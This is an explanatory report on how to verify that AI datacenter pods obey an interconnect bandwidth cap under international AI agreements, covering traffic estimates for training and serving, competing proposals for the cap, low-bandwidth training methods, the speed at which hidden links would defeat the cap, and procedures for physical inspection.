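# Verifying that AI datacenter hardware communicates only through a throttled channel

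## What the rule restricts and what has to be verified

An interconnect bandwidth limit, a rule proposed for agreements about AI, caps how fast a group of AI chips may exchange data with anything outside the group. It does not restrict traffic within the group. Under the cap, a datacenter's owner could still serve finished models to users but could not practically train a large new one. Supporters intend the rule for governments that want to slow or pause the training of ever larger models but do not trust each other to do it. An outsider would therefore have to verify that the cap is being followed, ideally without learning anything about the owner's models, code or customers.

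### What travels between the chips

Large AI models run on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A server, or node, holds several of them, connected by very fast internal links. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) put the usual internal link between Nvidia's A100 chips at about 600 gigabytes per second. The Ethernet cable between the two nodes of their test cluster could carry about 12 gigabytes per second. Nodes are stacked in cabinets called racks. In some recent designs, fast links join all the chips in a rack, so the rack behaves like one big node. Network cards connect the nodes to switches, and layers of switches join the racks into a cluster of thousands of chips. There is usually also a slower management network, which technicians use to restart machines and update their firmware.

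Engineers call traffic between machines inside a datacenter east-west, and traffic between the datacenter and the outside world north-south. A user's question arrives north-south. Two halves of a training run exchange data east-west, or north-south if they are in different buildings. The proposed cap can apply to both kinds of traffic, because it is set at the edge of a pod. A pod is a group of chips that may communicate freely with each other but only at a capped rate with anything else, whether in the next rack or on another continent. The declared connection between a pod and everything outside it is the pod's uplink.

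The cap depends on a large difference between what training and serving send over that uplink. A large model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers called weights. During training, chips run a batch of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and compute the small change to each weight that would reduce the error. The list of these changes, called the gradient, is as long as the list of weights. Training on one pod would take far too long, so developers run many copies of the model in parallel on different text. After each step, the copies must average their gradients and all apply the same change, or their weights will diverge. Each copy therefore sends and receives data the size of the whole model every few seconds, for weeks or months.

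Serving has no such step. One copy of the model takes in a user's text as tokens (word fragments of a couple of bytes each) and produces new tokens without needing anything from the other copies. The chips within a pod still exchange a lot of data, because a large model is split across chips that must pass intermediate results to each other, so the rule does not restrict that traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that the gradients crossing the pod's edge in training amount to about 1.5 million times as much data as the tokens crossing it in serving, before either is compressed.

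The gap reflects how people train models today, and it can shrink. With DiLoCo, a distributed training method, each copy of the model takes hundreds of training steps before it shares anything. A developer could also split a very large model across pods, so that only intermediate results cross the uplinks. Scher and Thiergart find a much narrower gap in that case, though still at least a thousandfold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also raise concerns about reinforcement learning, in which the model spends most of its time generating text and learns from scores, and LoRA, a technique that trains only a small fraction of a model's weights. They leave both to future work. The rule also does not restrict training that fits inside a single pod. Even a perfectly verified cap would therefore show only that the pods are not training together by any method whose traffic exceeds the cap.

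### Two claims, one of them negative

Verifying compliance with the rule means checking that traffic on each pod's uplink stays under the cap and that no other data path leads in or out of the pod.

The claim about the uplink concerns a single connection, and both sides know where it is. An inspector can have a device fitted there, read its counter and compare the reading with the cap. The owner may try to rig the counter, and building one that neither side can rig takes substantial work.

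Verifying that no other path exists requires checking the whole datacenter, including every network socket on every node, the management ports, the spare cards, and anything someone might have hidden inside a power supply. Even a hundred clean searches would not quite prove the claim, because a single overlooked link makes it false. An honest owner can do little to help, since he can show the log of an uplink but can prove that there are no other links only by opening everything to inspection. A company with trade secrets in the building will resist that.

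The low cap makes verification harder, because a hidden link can be useful even if it is much slower than a datacenter cable. Scher and Thiergart point out that about 500 megabits per second, the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed training run. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shell that blocks radio. An inspector needs to exclude only links fast enough to help with training, because slower ones do not undermine the agreement.

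Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment shows how easily a count of links can be incomplete. Their protocol requires the owner to attest that the monitoring software accounts for every link between nodes and that nobody has tampered with its figures. Their prototype, which had two nodes and four chips, measured traffic only on the main Ethernet card and the internal bus. They acknowledge that a full monitor would have to cover all the physical network cards and the management networks too. They also call this version "trivially spoofable" because the software ran on the owner's machines. They built the prototype to show the difference in traffic between training and serving, and it does that well. But it lacked a complete count even with four chips and a cooperative operator, and getting one would be much harder in a hall with tens of thousands of chips run by an operator under suspicion.

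*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for the whole field. It separates checking that an owner's declared uses of AI chips obey the rules from checking that no undeclared uses exist, and it divides the search for undeclared uses between known datacenters and secret ones. Looking for hidden links is part of the search in known datacenters. Finding secret datacenters is a separate problem, which Scher and Thiergart would handle mainly by tracking chips through the supply chain.

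### From export control to arms control

The idea first appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the notice with which the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on sales of advanced chips to China and other countries. In it, officials asked the public for designs that would make a chip safe to exempt from those limits. Their example was a product containing up to 256 AI chips that could not communicate with anything outside the product faster than one gigabyte per second in at least one direction. A buyer could train small or medium models on it but could not combine many such products to train a very large one. The notice did not impose this limit on communication speed.

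In January 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, whose subtitle repeats the heading of the Bureau's question nearly word for word. They called the design Fixed Set, meaning a small set of chips that are tightly networked together but hard to network with chips outside the set. Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit them with introducing the mechanism. They do seem to have introduced the name, but the Bureau had already sketched the basic idea.

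*What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like* (Shah, February 2024) describes a parallel proposal by researchers from OpenAI and three universities to limit the bandwidth of chip clusters. Chip makers were an obvious obstacle. The analyst Nathan Brookwood told Shah that they were all racing to build the fastest product they could and would not welcome anything that slowed it down.

Scher and Thiergart's version, published that November, largely avoids this objection because it puts the limit in networking equipment instead of on the chip. The owner rewires existing chips into pods behind this equipment, which has a physical switch between normal speed and a very low speed. Inspectors and cameras check the equipment and the position of the switch. Nobody has to redesign the chips, and the parties can lift the cap if they come to think large training runs are safe. Scher and Thiergart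 admit that this flexibility also makes the arrangement easy to abandon, since a government that changes its mind can rewire the chips.

Moving from Fixed Set products to retrofits also changed what has to be verified. A Fixed Set product has the limit built in, so verification means checking that the manufacturer built it well. In a retrofit, the limit is a property of a whole room of equipment that belongs to the party under suspicion. The suggested cap also fell to one megabit per second, which is eight thousand times lower than the Bureau's example, and correspondingly slower hidden links now matter.

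*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists a datacenter exceeding an agreed networking limit among the violations that a treaty would have to detect. Baker and colleagues (July 2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. None of the six is a bandwidth cap, but the staff and intelligence layers could still help verify one, because a technician who ran an undeclared cable may talk about it even if the instruments missed it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) outlines a scheme that combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in datacenters with a separate datacenter that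 both sides have checked and can use for confidential computations.

Some researchers doubt that the cap will last. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) cite Google DeepMind research in which distributed training reached comparable results with about 100 times less bandwidth. They conclude that network limits make sense only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computation. The objection is strong against a loose cap like the Bureau's gigabyte per second, but weaker against Scher and Thiergart's figure, which already allows for a ten-thousandfold saving in communication. However, Scher and Thiergart call that allowance rough and a large source of error.

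These sources come from a small group of people. Kulp also co-wrote the Baker report, and Scher co-wrote the Harack report and supervised Sarbakysh and Moskvin's project. Agreement among the sources is therefore weaker evidence than their number would suggest.

As of December 2026, no law or international agreement appears to impose such a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is only a proposal by researchers, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and verify how owners use their chips. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin still wrote of companies adopting interconnect limits voluntarily before any regulator required them. The closest existing measure they mention is at the AI company Anthropic, which limits outgoing bandwidth to make its model weights harder to steal.

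### Limiters and taps

A limiter is the device or software that enforces the cap. It tracks only how many bytes pass and how fast, so it works equally well if the owner encrypts all the traffic. A network tap, by contrast, copies or fingerprints the traffic so that someone can later check what the chips were doing.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how a tap could do this without giving inspectors the traffic. The tap computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes at all. The inspectors receive only signed hashes, and the owner keeps the full record. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner must feed the matching records into an isolated evaluation facility. Machines there confirm that each record fits its hash, rerun the computation to check whether the declared model produces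 the recorded output, and release only a result in an agreed format.

An inspector can use a working limiter to establish that the uplink carried no more than a set number of bytes in a given time, and can infer that the pod did not exchange a large model's gradients over it. The inspector cannot tell which model the pod was serving, or whether someone was training a small one inside. Records from a tap could in principle tie every pass through a model to particular hardware at a particular time. Cankaya thinks agreements will need that much detail, because coarse figures such as the ratio of training to serving are weak evidence that an owner runs only approved models for permitted purposes. That is surely right for rules about approved models and uses, but a tap supplies more than is needed for a rule that aims only to stop pods from training together, and it takes more work to develop.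 Baker and colleagues still list suitable taps, methods for analysing their data and trusted clusters for the analysis among the open research problems. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that an engineering team could deploy a software limiter in a couple of person-weeks, though one that a hostile owner could not fake would certainly take longer.

Neither device detects traffic on a cable it is not attached to. A tap can still help indirectly with hidden links, because if the recorded work accounts for nearly all the hours the chips ran, little time remains for secret training. A limiter offers no such help, since a pod training over a hidden link can show a quiet uplink that complies with the rule. Anyone who chooses the limiter, which is cheaper and more discreet, therefore relies much more on the claim that no other path exists.

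### What each side fears

This literature calls the party that owns and runs the datacenter the prover, and the party that checks its claims the verifier. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, assumes a worst case in which each party is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, with some of the best hackers in the world. In this scenario, the prover wants to break the agreement in secret, and the verifier wants to use the inspections to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. Neither can therefore rely on a chip the other made, and the prover may insist on inspection teams of mixed backgrounds whose members watch each other.

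A main advantage of the bandwidth cap, according to Scher and Thiergart, is that the verifier never needs access to algorithms, weights or data. That is true for the uplink. But to establish that there is no other path, someone has to inspect the prover's racks closely and perhaps look inside the servers, which gives the prover reason to fear theft again.

If the verifier had to make a hidden link physically impossible, the whole scheme would probably fail here. Cankaya argues that it does not have to, and borrows a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to get away with it, because exposure would cost it more than cheating gains. Write *p* for the probability of detection, *C* for the cost of exposure and *G* for the gain. Cheating stops paying once

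*p* × *C* > *G*.

If being exposed would harm a state twenty times as much as a secret training run would benefit it, any chance of detection above 5 percent is enough to deter it. Repeated inspections also help, because a hidden link has to stay in place for the whole training run. If each inspection independently has a 10 percent chance of finding the link, twelve inspections have about a 72 percent chance of finding it. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the harm, the benefit or the chance of detection for a real datacenter.

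The assumption that inspections are independent is also optimistic. Cankaya concedes that a prover can rehearse on a replica of the inspected facility and use only tricks that have worked there reliably. If the inspectors' instruments cannot detect a link in the first inspection, the same instruments will miss it in the twelfth, so adding a second kind of search helps more than repeating the first. Ambiguous findings also weaken deterrence, because a prover who can pass them off as malfunctions faces a lower expected penalty. The model covers only provers who want to hide their cheating, not a government that openly withdraws from the agreement, although the other parties would at least know that it had.

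The formula also requires a value for the gain. Cankaya doesn't give one, but asks readers how large a covert training run would have to be to defeat the purpose of a slowdown. The size of the run that a hidden link could support depends on how much data the link can carry.

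## Setting the cap and finding how fast a hidden link must be to defeat it

A useful cap must allow enough bandwidth for serving a model but too little for training one. The gap between these two bandwidths depends on the model, the chips and the training method, and researchers have proposed caps that differ by a factor of a thousand. The calculation used to set the cap also gives the speed at which a hidden link starts to defeat it. Network engineers usually measure speed in bits and programmers in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so 1 MB/s equals 8 Mbit/s.

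### From traffic estimates to a cap

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the traffic from training and serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per number, its gradient is 1.342 terabytes. If each copy sends and receives that much every ten seconds, training traffic comes to about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, which they round down to 10¹¹. For serving, they assume 72 GPUs that each handle 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token. That comes to 1.4 million bytes per second, or roughly 10⁶. Training therefore needs about a hundred thousand times as much bandwidth as serving.

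Scher and Thiergart's ratio of 1.5 million was larger mainly because they assumed much slower serving. They used a figure from Meta's Llama 3.1 that works out to about 310 tokens per second per GPU. As serving software improves, each pod needs more bandwidth for legitimate work, so a cap based on old figures could be too low for honest operators.

To set their cap of 1 Mbit/s, Scher and Thiergart start with the largest Llama 3.1 model, trained in pods of 128 GPUs. Each pod would have to move 812 GB every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s in each direction. They then suppose that a cheater exchanges gradients a hundred times less often and compresses them a hundredfold, which lowers the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. They want this improved method to run about a hundred times slower than normal, so they divide by roughly a hundred again.

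Scher and Thiergart's cap, 0.125 MB/s, is only one and a half times the 0.085 MB/s they expected serving to need, and less than a tenth of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's serving estimate. Scher and Thiergart think operators could compress tokens to less than one bit each, which would restore some of the margin. They also calculated that if a cheater split one enormous model across 128 pods, the cap would limit it to 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Llama's training ran about 2,000 times faster than the higher figure.

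### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin checked the difference on their two-node cluster. For training, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a smaller mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. In both runs, each chip stored a slice of the model and fetched the other slices as it needed them. Traffic between the nodes averaged 2 to 3 GB/s.

Serving text from a 70-billion-weight Llama model produced about 10 KB/s of traffic. Image generation needed the most bandwidth of anything served, peaking near 700 KB/s at one request every two seconds. Short videos needed less because each clip took so long to compute. The researchers set the cap at 1 MB/s, which is above the traffic from everything they served. Their ordinary training runs used at least 2,000 times as much bandwidth as the cap allows.

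They then tried to get training past the limit with DiLoCo, letting each node take 500 steps between exchanges. At each exchange, the nodes average the changes in their weights, and a second optimiser uses the average to update the shared model. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The remaining traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which stood out against the 10 KB/s of text serving.

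The experiment is weak evidence about what a determined cheater could do. The models fit on one or two chips, whereas a commercial service may spread one model over dozens. The links inside each node were about twenty times slower than in a good production machine. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also did not try to smooth or compress the DiLoCo traffic, and they acknowledge testing only a basic version.

### Training over slow links in 2026

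Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that the original DiLoCo reduces total traffic but leaves the peaks as high as before. An improved version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different steps while training continues, which replaces the bursts with steady, lower traffic. Their own method, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets each group of chips continue without waiting for the others. It matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights, and in a test with a 5-billion-weight model it needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

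The largest such run used much slower links. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-weight model over the ordinary internet. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. With downloads limited to 500 Mbit/s and uploads to 110 Mbit/s, they trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. The finished model scored about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in a datacenter on nearly twice as much text.

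Each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update, stored each at very low precision, and kept the remainder to add to later updates. This made the updates 146 times smaller than they would have been with 32-bit numbers, and participants exchanged them only once every 30 steps. Compared with Scher and Thiergart's baseline of sending 16-bit gradients at every step, the total reduction is about 2,200-fold. This is within their allowance of 10,000-fold, but only by a factor of about five.

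These methods also put Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 MB/s in doubt. At 2 GB/s, their ordinary run would have taken about 5,000 seconds to move 10 TB. If the DiLoCo run had lasted as long and spread its 100 GB evenly, it would have averaged 20 MB/s, twenty times the limit. Compression like that used by Lidin and colleagues would lower the average to between 0.1 and 0.3 MB/s. Nobody has tried combining DiLoCo with this compression on Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cluster, and it might harm the model, but their experiment gives no reason to think the limit would prevent such a run.

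In *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), participants swap small selections of weights directly with their peers instead of averaging everything at once. The paper reports better models with less communication than the comparable methods tested, and steady progress when links temporarily slow down. A cheater could therefore use such a method over an unreliable hidden link.

In most of these methods, however, every participant holds a complete copy of the model. A model too large for one pod has to be divided among several, which must then work in lockstep, as *Agora* (2026) describes for chips that share a model.

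### A pod too small for the next model

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026) proposes a design based on that memory limit. Each pod would be just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model, so that a much bigger model could not be trained inside it. The example pod is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs with 13.5 TB of GPU memory, or 30.5 TB including the memory attached to the rack's CPUs. The permitted model has 6 trillion weights, which is Lucid Computing's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable, and takes up about 6 TB.

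The cheater in this scenario wants to train a model ten times larger, with 60 trillion weights. Training needs more memory than serving, because the chips must also store gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Even at 8 bytes per weight, which is a low estimate, a single copy of the model needs 480 TB and would fill at least 16 pods.

Lucid Computing sets the cap at 1 Gbit/s, or 125 MB/s, in each direction, averaged over a minute. It calculates that a busy pod could read at most 450,000 tokens a second, or 5 to 6 MB/s including packaging. Requests full of images could raise that to 30 to 60 MB/s, so the cap is at least double the worst case.

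The design also includes a random router, which sends every request to a pod chosen at random from a group of at least 100. Pods cannot contact each other directly. Answers go back to the sender, so a cheater can easily collect data from the pods. But getting data to a particular pod takes many attempts, and each miss uses another pod's capped bandwidth.

A cheater who cannot fit the model in one pod would probably use pipeline parallelism, which divides the model's layers into stages and gives each pod one or more of them. Tokens pass forward through the stages, and error signals pass back. SWARM, published in 2023, is a version for slow and unreliable networks, in which a machine sends its output to any available machine that holds the next stage. It has worked for models of about a billion weights. Scher and Thiergart put the speed of the links it used at 500 Mbit/s, while Lucid Computing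 puts it at under 200 Mbit/s. A SWARM machine can choose among suitable recipients, but the random router sends most of a pod's output to pods that hold the wrong stage.

Lucid Computing turns this into a formula for the slowdown factor *I*, the number of times more chip-hours a run needs under the restrictions than without them:

*I* ≥ *τ*₀ · 2(*S* − 1) · *b* / (*f* · *β*)

The top line is the incoming data that an average pod would need to train at full speed:

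- *τ*₀ is the number of tokens per second that each pod contributes when nothing restricts it. Lucid Computing's figure is 12,000.
- *S* is the number of stages. There are *S* − 1 boundaries between them, and each token crosses every boundary twice, once going forward and once as an error signal coming back.
- *b* is the number of bytes in each crossing. An intermediate result here is a list of 16,384 numbers of two bytes each, or about 32 KB.

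The bottom line is the useful data that can actually reach the pod:

- *β* is the bandwidth cap, 125 MB/s.
- *f* is the fraction of pods that hold the stage for which a message is meant. The router delivers only that fraction of the traffic to a pod that can use it.

The cheater can't raise *f* by dividing the model into more, smaller stages and putting several on each pod, because the pods' total memory limits how many copies of the model they can hold. If a pod has memory *m* and the training run needs memory *Σ*, then *f* = *m*/*Σ* however many stages there are. With 30.5 TB per pod and 480 TB for the run, *f* is about 1/16, and the model needs at least 16 stages.

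With those values, each pod needs about 11.8 GB/s and receives 7.8 MB/s of useful data, so training runs about 1,500 times slower. If the cheater compresses the intermediate results fourfold, the slowdown falls to about 370 times. Lucid Computing gives 350 times as its conservative lower bound. DiLoCo does little to reduce the slowdown, because the pods that share one copy of the model must still exchange intermediate results for every token.

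A slowdown of that size would probably be prohibitive. Lucid Computing's reference run would normally take 440 pods three months. Slowed by a factor of 370, it would take 10,000 pods about four years and cost an estimated 50 to 100 billion dollars.

### How the floor falls to 25

The floor depends heavily on who decides which pods share a router. If the operator decides, he can put the same stage on every pod behind one router. Every random delivery then reaches a pod that can use it, so *f* rises to 1 and the slowdown drops to about 90 with 16 stages. Fourfold compression reduces it to about 25. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, a cheater would need 30 to 70 hours to move the model's stages back into place through the capped uplinks.

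Undeclared storage would also raise *f*, because each pod could then hold more of the model. To handle uneven loads, Lucid Computing suggests that an overloaded pod might signal the router to send it nothing for a few seconds. But if enough pods did this at once, they could steer messages towards the remaining pods, so the design would have to limit these signals.

The formula deserves some caution. Lucid Computing says that an AI research run with Claude produced the appendix containing it, and that nobody has yet built or attacked the system. The company also calls the argument about random delivery heuristic. Still, the formula is simple enough to check by hand, and most of its assumptions favour the cheater. It ignores hardware failures, idle time and the difficulty of synchronising thousands of pods.

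The assumption about compression is the most likely to change. Lucid Computing notes that the evidence for strong compression of intermediate results comes from fine-tuning models of up to 1.5 billion weights. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) has since reported such compression, with a modest penalty, in models trained from scratch, although none had more than a billion weights. Lucid Computing estimates that eightfold compression and an unusually narrow model would together lower the floor from 350 to about 140.

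The memory limit is effective against DiLoCo because DiLoCo needs a complete copy of the model at each site. Researchers are also trying to remove that need. *FoMoE* (2026) proposes doing so with a federation of mixture-of-experts models. If something like it worked at the largest scale, the calculation would have to be redone with different assumptions.

### Why the proposed caps differ a hundredfold

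Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s is 125 times the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin used. Much of the difference comes from the number of chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran their image generator on a node with two older chips, and it peaked at 0.7 MB/s. A rack of 72 chips, each producing images at the same rate, would peak at about 25 MB/s, close to Lucid Computing's range for image-heavy work.

How tokens are packaged can matter just as much. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (April 2026), estimates the traffic from a pod of 256 GPUs producing 385,000 tokens a second. Many AI services send each token to the user separately, wrapped in about 250 bytes of labels and formatting, which brings the total to 96 MB/s, or 0.77 Gbit/s. The text alone, at two bytes per token, would take less than 1 MB/s, so an operator who bundled tokens before they left the pod could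 operate under a much lower cap.

The proposals also aim to stop different things. Scher and Thiergart want a cap low enough to prevent pods from training together even when each holds a complete copy of the model. Lucid Computing can set a higher cap because it is mainly concerned with models that don't fit in a pod, for which the memory limit and the router add to the effect of the cap.

For smaller models, a high cap may accomplish very little. At 8 bytes per weight, Lucid Computing's pod has enough GPU memory to train a model of about 1.7 trillion weights. With the compression that Lidin and colleagues used, each pod would have to send about 47 GB per exchange. That takes around six minutes at 1 Gbit/s, which is tolerable if the pods exchange updates about every 20 minutes. At 1 Mbit/s, it takes more than four days.

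Lucid Computing says its cap and router would still prevent such runs from spreading efficiently over many pods, but this seems too strong. The router's penalty depends on *f*, and when every pod holds the whole model, every pod can use the same update, so *f* is 1. The design would have to rely on its other rules, such as allowing only ordinary requests and answers through the uplink. A treaty meant to stop all joint training by pods would need a cap much closer to Scher and Thiergart's.

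### How fast a hidden link has to be

Lucid Computing's formula assumes that no hidden links exist. The following extension is an original calculation and does not come from Lucid Computing. Suppose that every pod has a hidden link that brings in *h* bytes per second directly from the pods holding the neighbouring stages. This traffic avoids both the cap and the router, so all of it is useful:

*I* ≈ *τ*₀ · 2(*S* − 1) · *b* / (*f* · *β* + *h*)

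With 16 stages, *f* = 1/16, and 32 KB per crossing, the slowdown is about 11.8 GB/s divided by (7.8 MB/s + *h*). A result below 1 means the network no longer slows training.

| Hidden link per pod | Slowdown | Slowdown with fourfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1,500 | about 380 |
| 1 Mbit/s | about 1,490 | about 370 |
| 100 Mbit/s | about 580 | about 145 |
| 500 Mbit/s | about 170 | about 40 |
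| 1 Gbit/s | about 90 | about 22 |
| 10 Gbit/s | about 9 | about 2 |

A hidden link of 1 Mbit/s would give this cheater almost no help, but a single good network cable would be fast enough to defeat the rule. To keep the slowdown above 100x, the verifier has to exclude links faster than about 0.9 Gbit/s per pod, or about 170 Mbit/s if fourfold compression works.

Lowering the official cap would not help much against a fast hidden link. Cutting the uplink from 1 Gbit/s to 1 Mbit/s raises the slowdown without hidden links to a factor of about 1.5 million, but a hidden link of 1 Gbit/s brings it back to about 94, almost the same as under the looser cap. Below a certain point, effort would be better spent searching for other connections than reducing the cap further.

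The cheater also needs many hidden links. At a slowdown of 9, Lucid Computing's reference run would need about 1,000 pods running for a full year, each with its own 10 Gbit/s connection. At a slowdown of 90, it would need about 10,000 pods. A verifier who inspects a random sample of pods therefore has a good chance of finding at least one link, if the inspection method can detect the kind of link used.

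The thresholds are lower for models that fit in a pod. Lidin and colleagues lost only about 5 percent of their computing time with 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up, so under a strict cap a hidden link of that speed could support joint training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training spread over many small sites and found that costs rise steeply as each site's bandwidth falls from 100 to 10 Mbit/s. A verifier who wants to prevent this kind of training should probably aim to exclude hidden links faster than about 10 Mbit/s per pod. A small radio could easily reach that speed, though the physical side channels measured so far are much slower.

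### Smuggling out results

A cheater who secretly runs an undeclared task inside the datacenter and sends out only the answers needs far less bandwidth than one who connects pods for training. Cankaya considers a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produces 100 million tokens a second. At 16 to 32 bits per token, smuggling out 0.1 percent of them would take 1.6 to 3.2 Mbit/s for the whole cluster, and 0.01 percent would take a tenth of that. Spread evenly over pods of 72 GPUs, 3.2 Mbit/s is about 2.3 kbit/s per pod, several hundred thousand times slower than the 1 Gbit/s links that matter for training a very large model.

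Cankaya calls the choice of 0.1 percent somewhat arbitrary. Whether that much output is worth hiding depends on what it contains. A hundred thousand tokens a second would be a lot of secret research or training data, but someone who wanted only a few important answers would need far fewer.

This threshold matters if the agreement also controls which models run and for what purpose. If the agreement only caps bandwidth, the prover doesn't need a hidden link to get results out, because he can encrypt them and send them through the permitted uplink. If the verifier also installs a network tap and checks the records, hidden links of a few kilobits per second become worth looking for. A search that is good enough to enforce the bandwidth cap could easily miss them.

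### Training that the cap leaves alone

Even if every hidden link could be excluded, a pod could still train a model on its own. At Lucid Computing's assumed speed, one pod performs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. The researchers' draft treaty to restrict the scale of AI training sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, which one pod would pass in about six weeks. Matching Lucid Computing's reference run of 10²⁷ operations would take one pod about 110 years. The cap therefore hinders training a new frontier model much more than training a smaller one that might still break the agreement.

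Reinforcement learning creates a different gap because it is mostly text generation, which looks like serving and fits easily through the uplink. Scher and Thiergart similarly warn that if producing synthetic data became the largest part of training, interconnect limits would leave most of the work unrestricted. But the pods that generate text need updated weights from time to time. Sending a 6 TB model through a 1 Gbit/s uplink takes about 13 hours, which would seriously delay a run that updated the whole model often.

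LoRA largely removes that obstacle, because the pods need to exchange only the small set of weights it trains, called an adapter. An adapter one thousandth the size of the 6 TB model would pass through the same uplink in 48 seconds. At 1 Mbit/s it would take 13 hours, so a strict cap would still restrain LoRA training across several pods. Neither cap affects an adapter that the operator trains and uses within one pod.

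Pods are also likely to grow. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs with 13.5 TB of memory. According to Cankaya, the planned NVL576 would have about 150 TB and could train an early-2026 frontier model within a single rack. Google already links more than 9,000 of its own AI chips in one pod. If an agreement counted any group of chips a manufacturer connects as one pod, a whole frontier training run might never use an uplink.

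With 150 TB per pod, the 60-trillion-weight model needs 4 stages instead of 16, and *f* in Lucid Computing's formula rises to almost a third. If each chip's speed and share of the uplink stay the same, the slowdown falls from about 1,500 to about 60, or 15 with fourfold compression. Faster chips would increase the slowdown again, because each pod would need more data to stay busy.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an adjustable limit on the number of chips that may connect, or on the total bandwidth between them, as an alternative to fixed pods. Such a limit could keep up with changes in rack design, but the parties would have to renegotiate it as chips improved. Under either approach, the agreement has to set how many chips and how much memory and storage a pod may contain, and the verifier has to check those quantities as well as the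 uplink's speed.

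## Inspecting the building, the racks and the servers

The prover first gives the inspectors a floor plan, a map showing both ends of every cable, and a list of the chips, memory and storage in each pod. The inspectors then look for anything in the building that doesn't match these documents. They can check the outside of every pod, but opening every server in a large datacenter would take too long, so they open a random sample.

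Proposals for AI verification describe only parts of this job. Lucid Computing wants inspectors to look inside GPU machines at least once and make random checks afterwards, but leaves a full analysis of physical security to later work. Nuclear inspection is the best guide to much of the rest, because rival states have let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites for decades.

### The floor plan and the cables

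The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. In a practice called design information verification, its inspectors compare a facility with its declared design, and visit during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or piping. Baker and colleagues suggest the same check for datacenters, to rule out a hidden room full of AI chips. Under a bandwidth cap, inspectors would have to look for much smaller spaces, because a cupboard could hold enough switches to connect hundreds of pods.

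During construction, inspectors can see into the walls and floors. In a finished hall, cables run under raised floors, above ceilings and through conduits, so inspectors have to lift panels, push cameras into ducts and check wall measurements against the building plans. Many of the datacenters an agreement first covers would already be built, so this slower search would be common.

Dividing the hall into pods makes the cable search easier, because inspectors can ignore the many links inside each pod and check only what crosses its edge: the uplink, the management cables, the power feeds and any cooling pipes. They follow each data cable to its far end and compare it with the map. The operator should remove any cable that leads nowhere, since someone could plug it in later. Inspectors also need to check the power cables and pipes, because a bare optical fibre, about as thick as a human hair,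 could run inside either.

At ten minutes per rack, twenty teams could check the edges of 10,000 racks in about two working weeks. That pace is a guess, and following cables through ducts would take extra time. But inspectors could plausibly do this part of the inspection for every pod.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors also need a complete list of racks, because they can't draw a sample from racks they don't know about. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed verifying compliance with rules on AI training by inspecting a random sample of chips. The proposal relies on chip-producing countries to track every chip, so that an owner can't declare fewer chips than it bought. In the datacenter, inspectors would match serial numbers against these records. Baker and colleagues also propose checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture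 to destruction, using identifiers that are hard to fake.

The count also shows whether each pod is within the permitted size. A rack with too many chips breaks the rule even without a hidden cable, and a missing chip may be in use elsewhere. A correct serial number shows that the chip is there, but someone may still have altered the server around it.

### What can carry data out of a server

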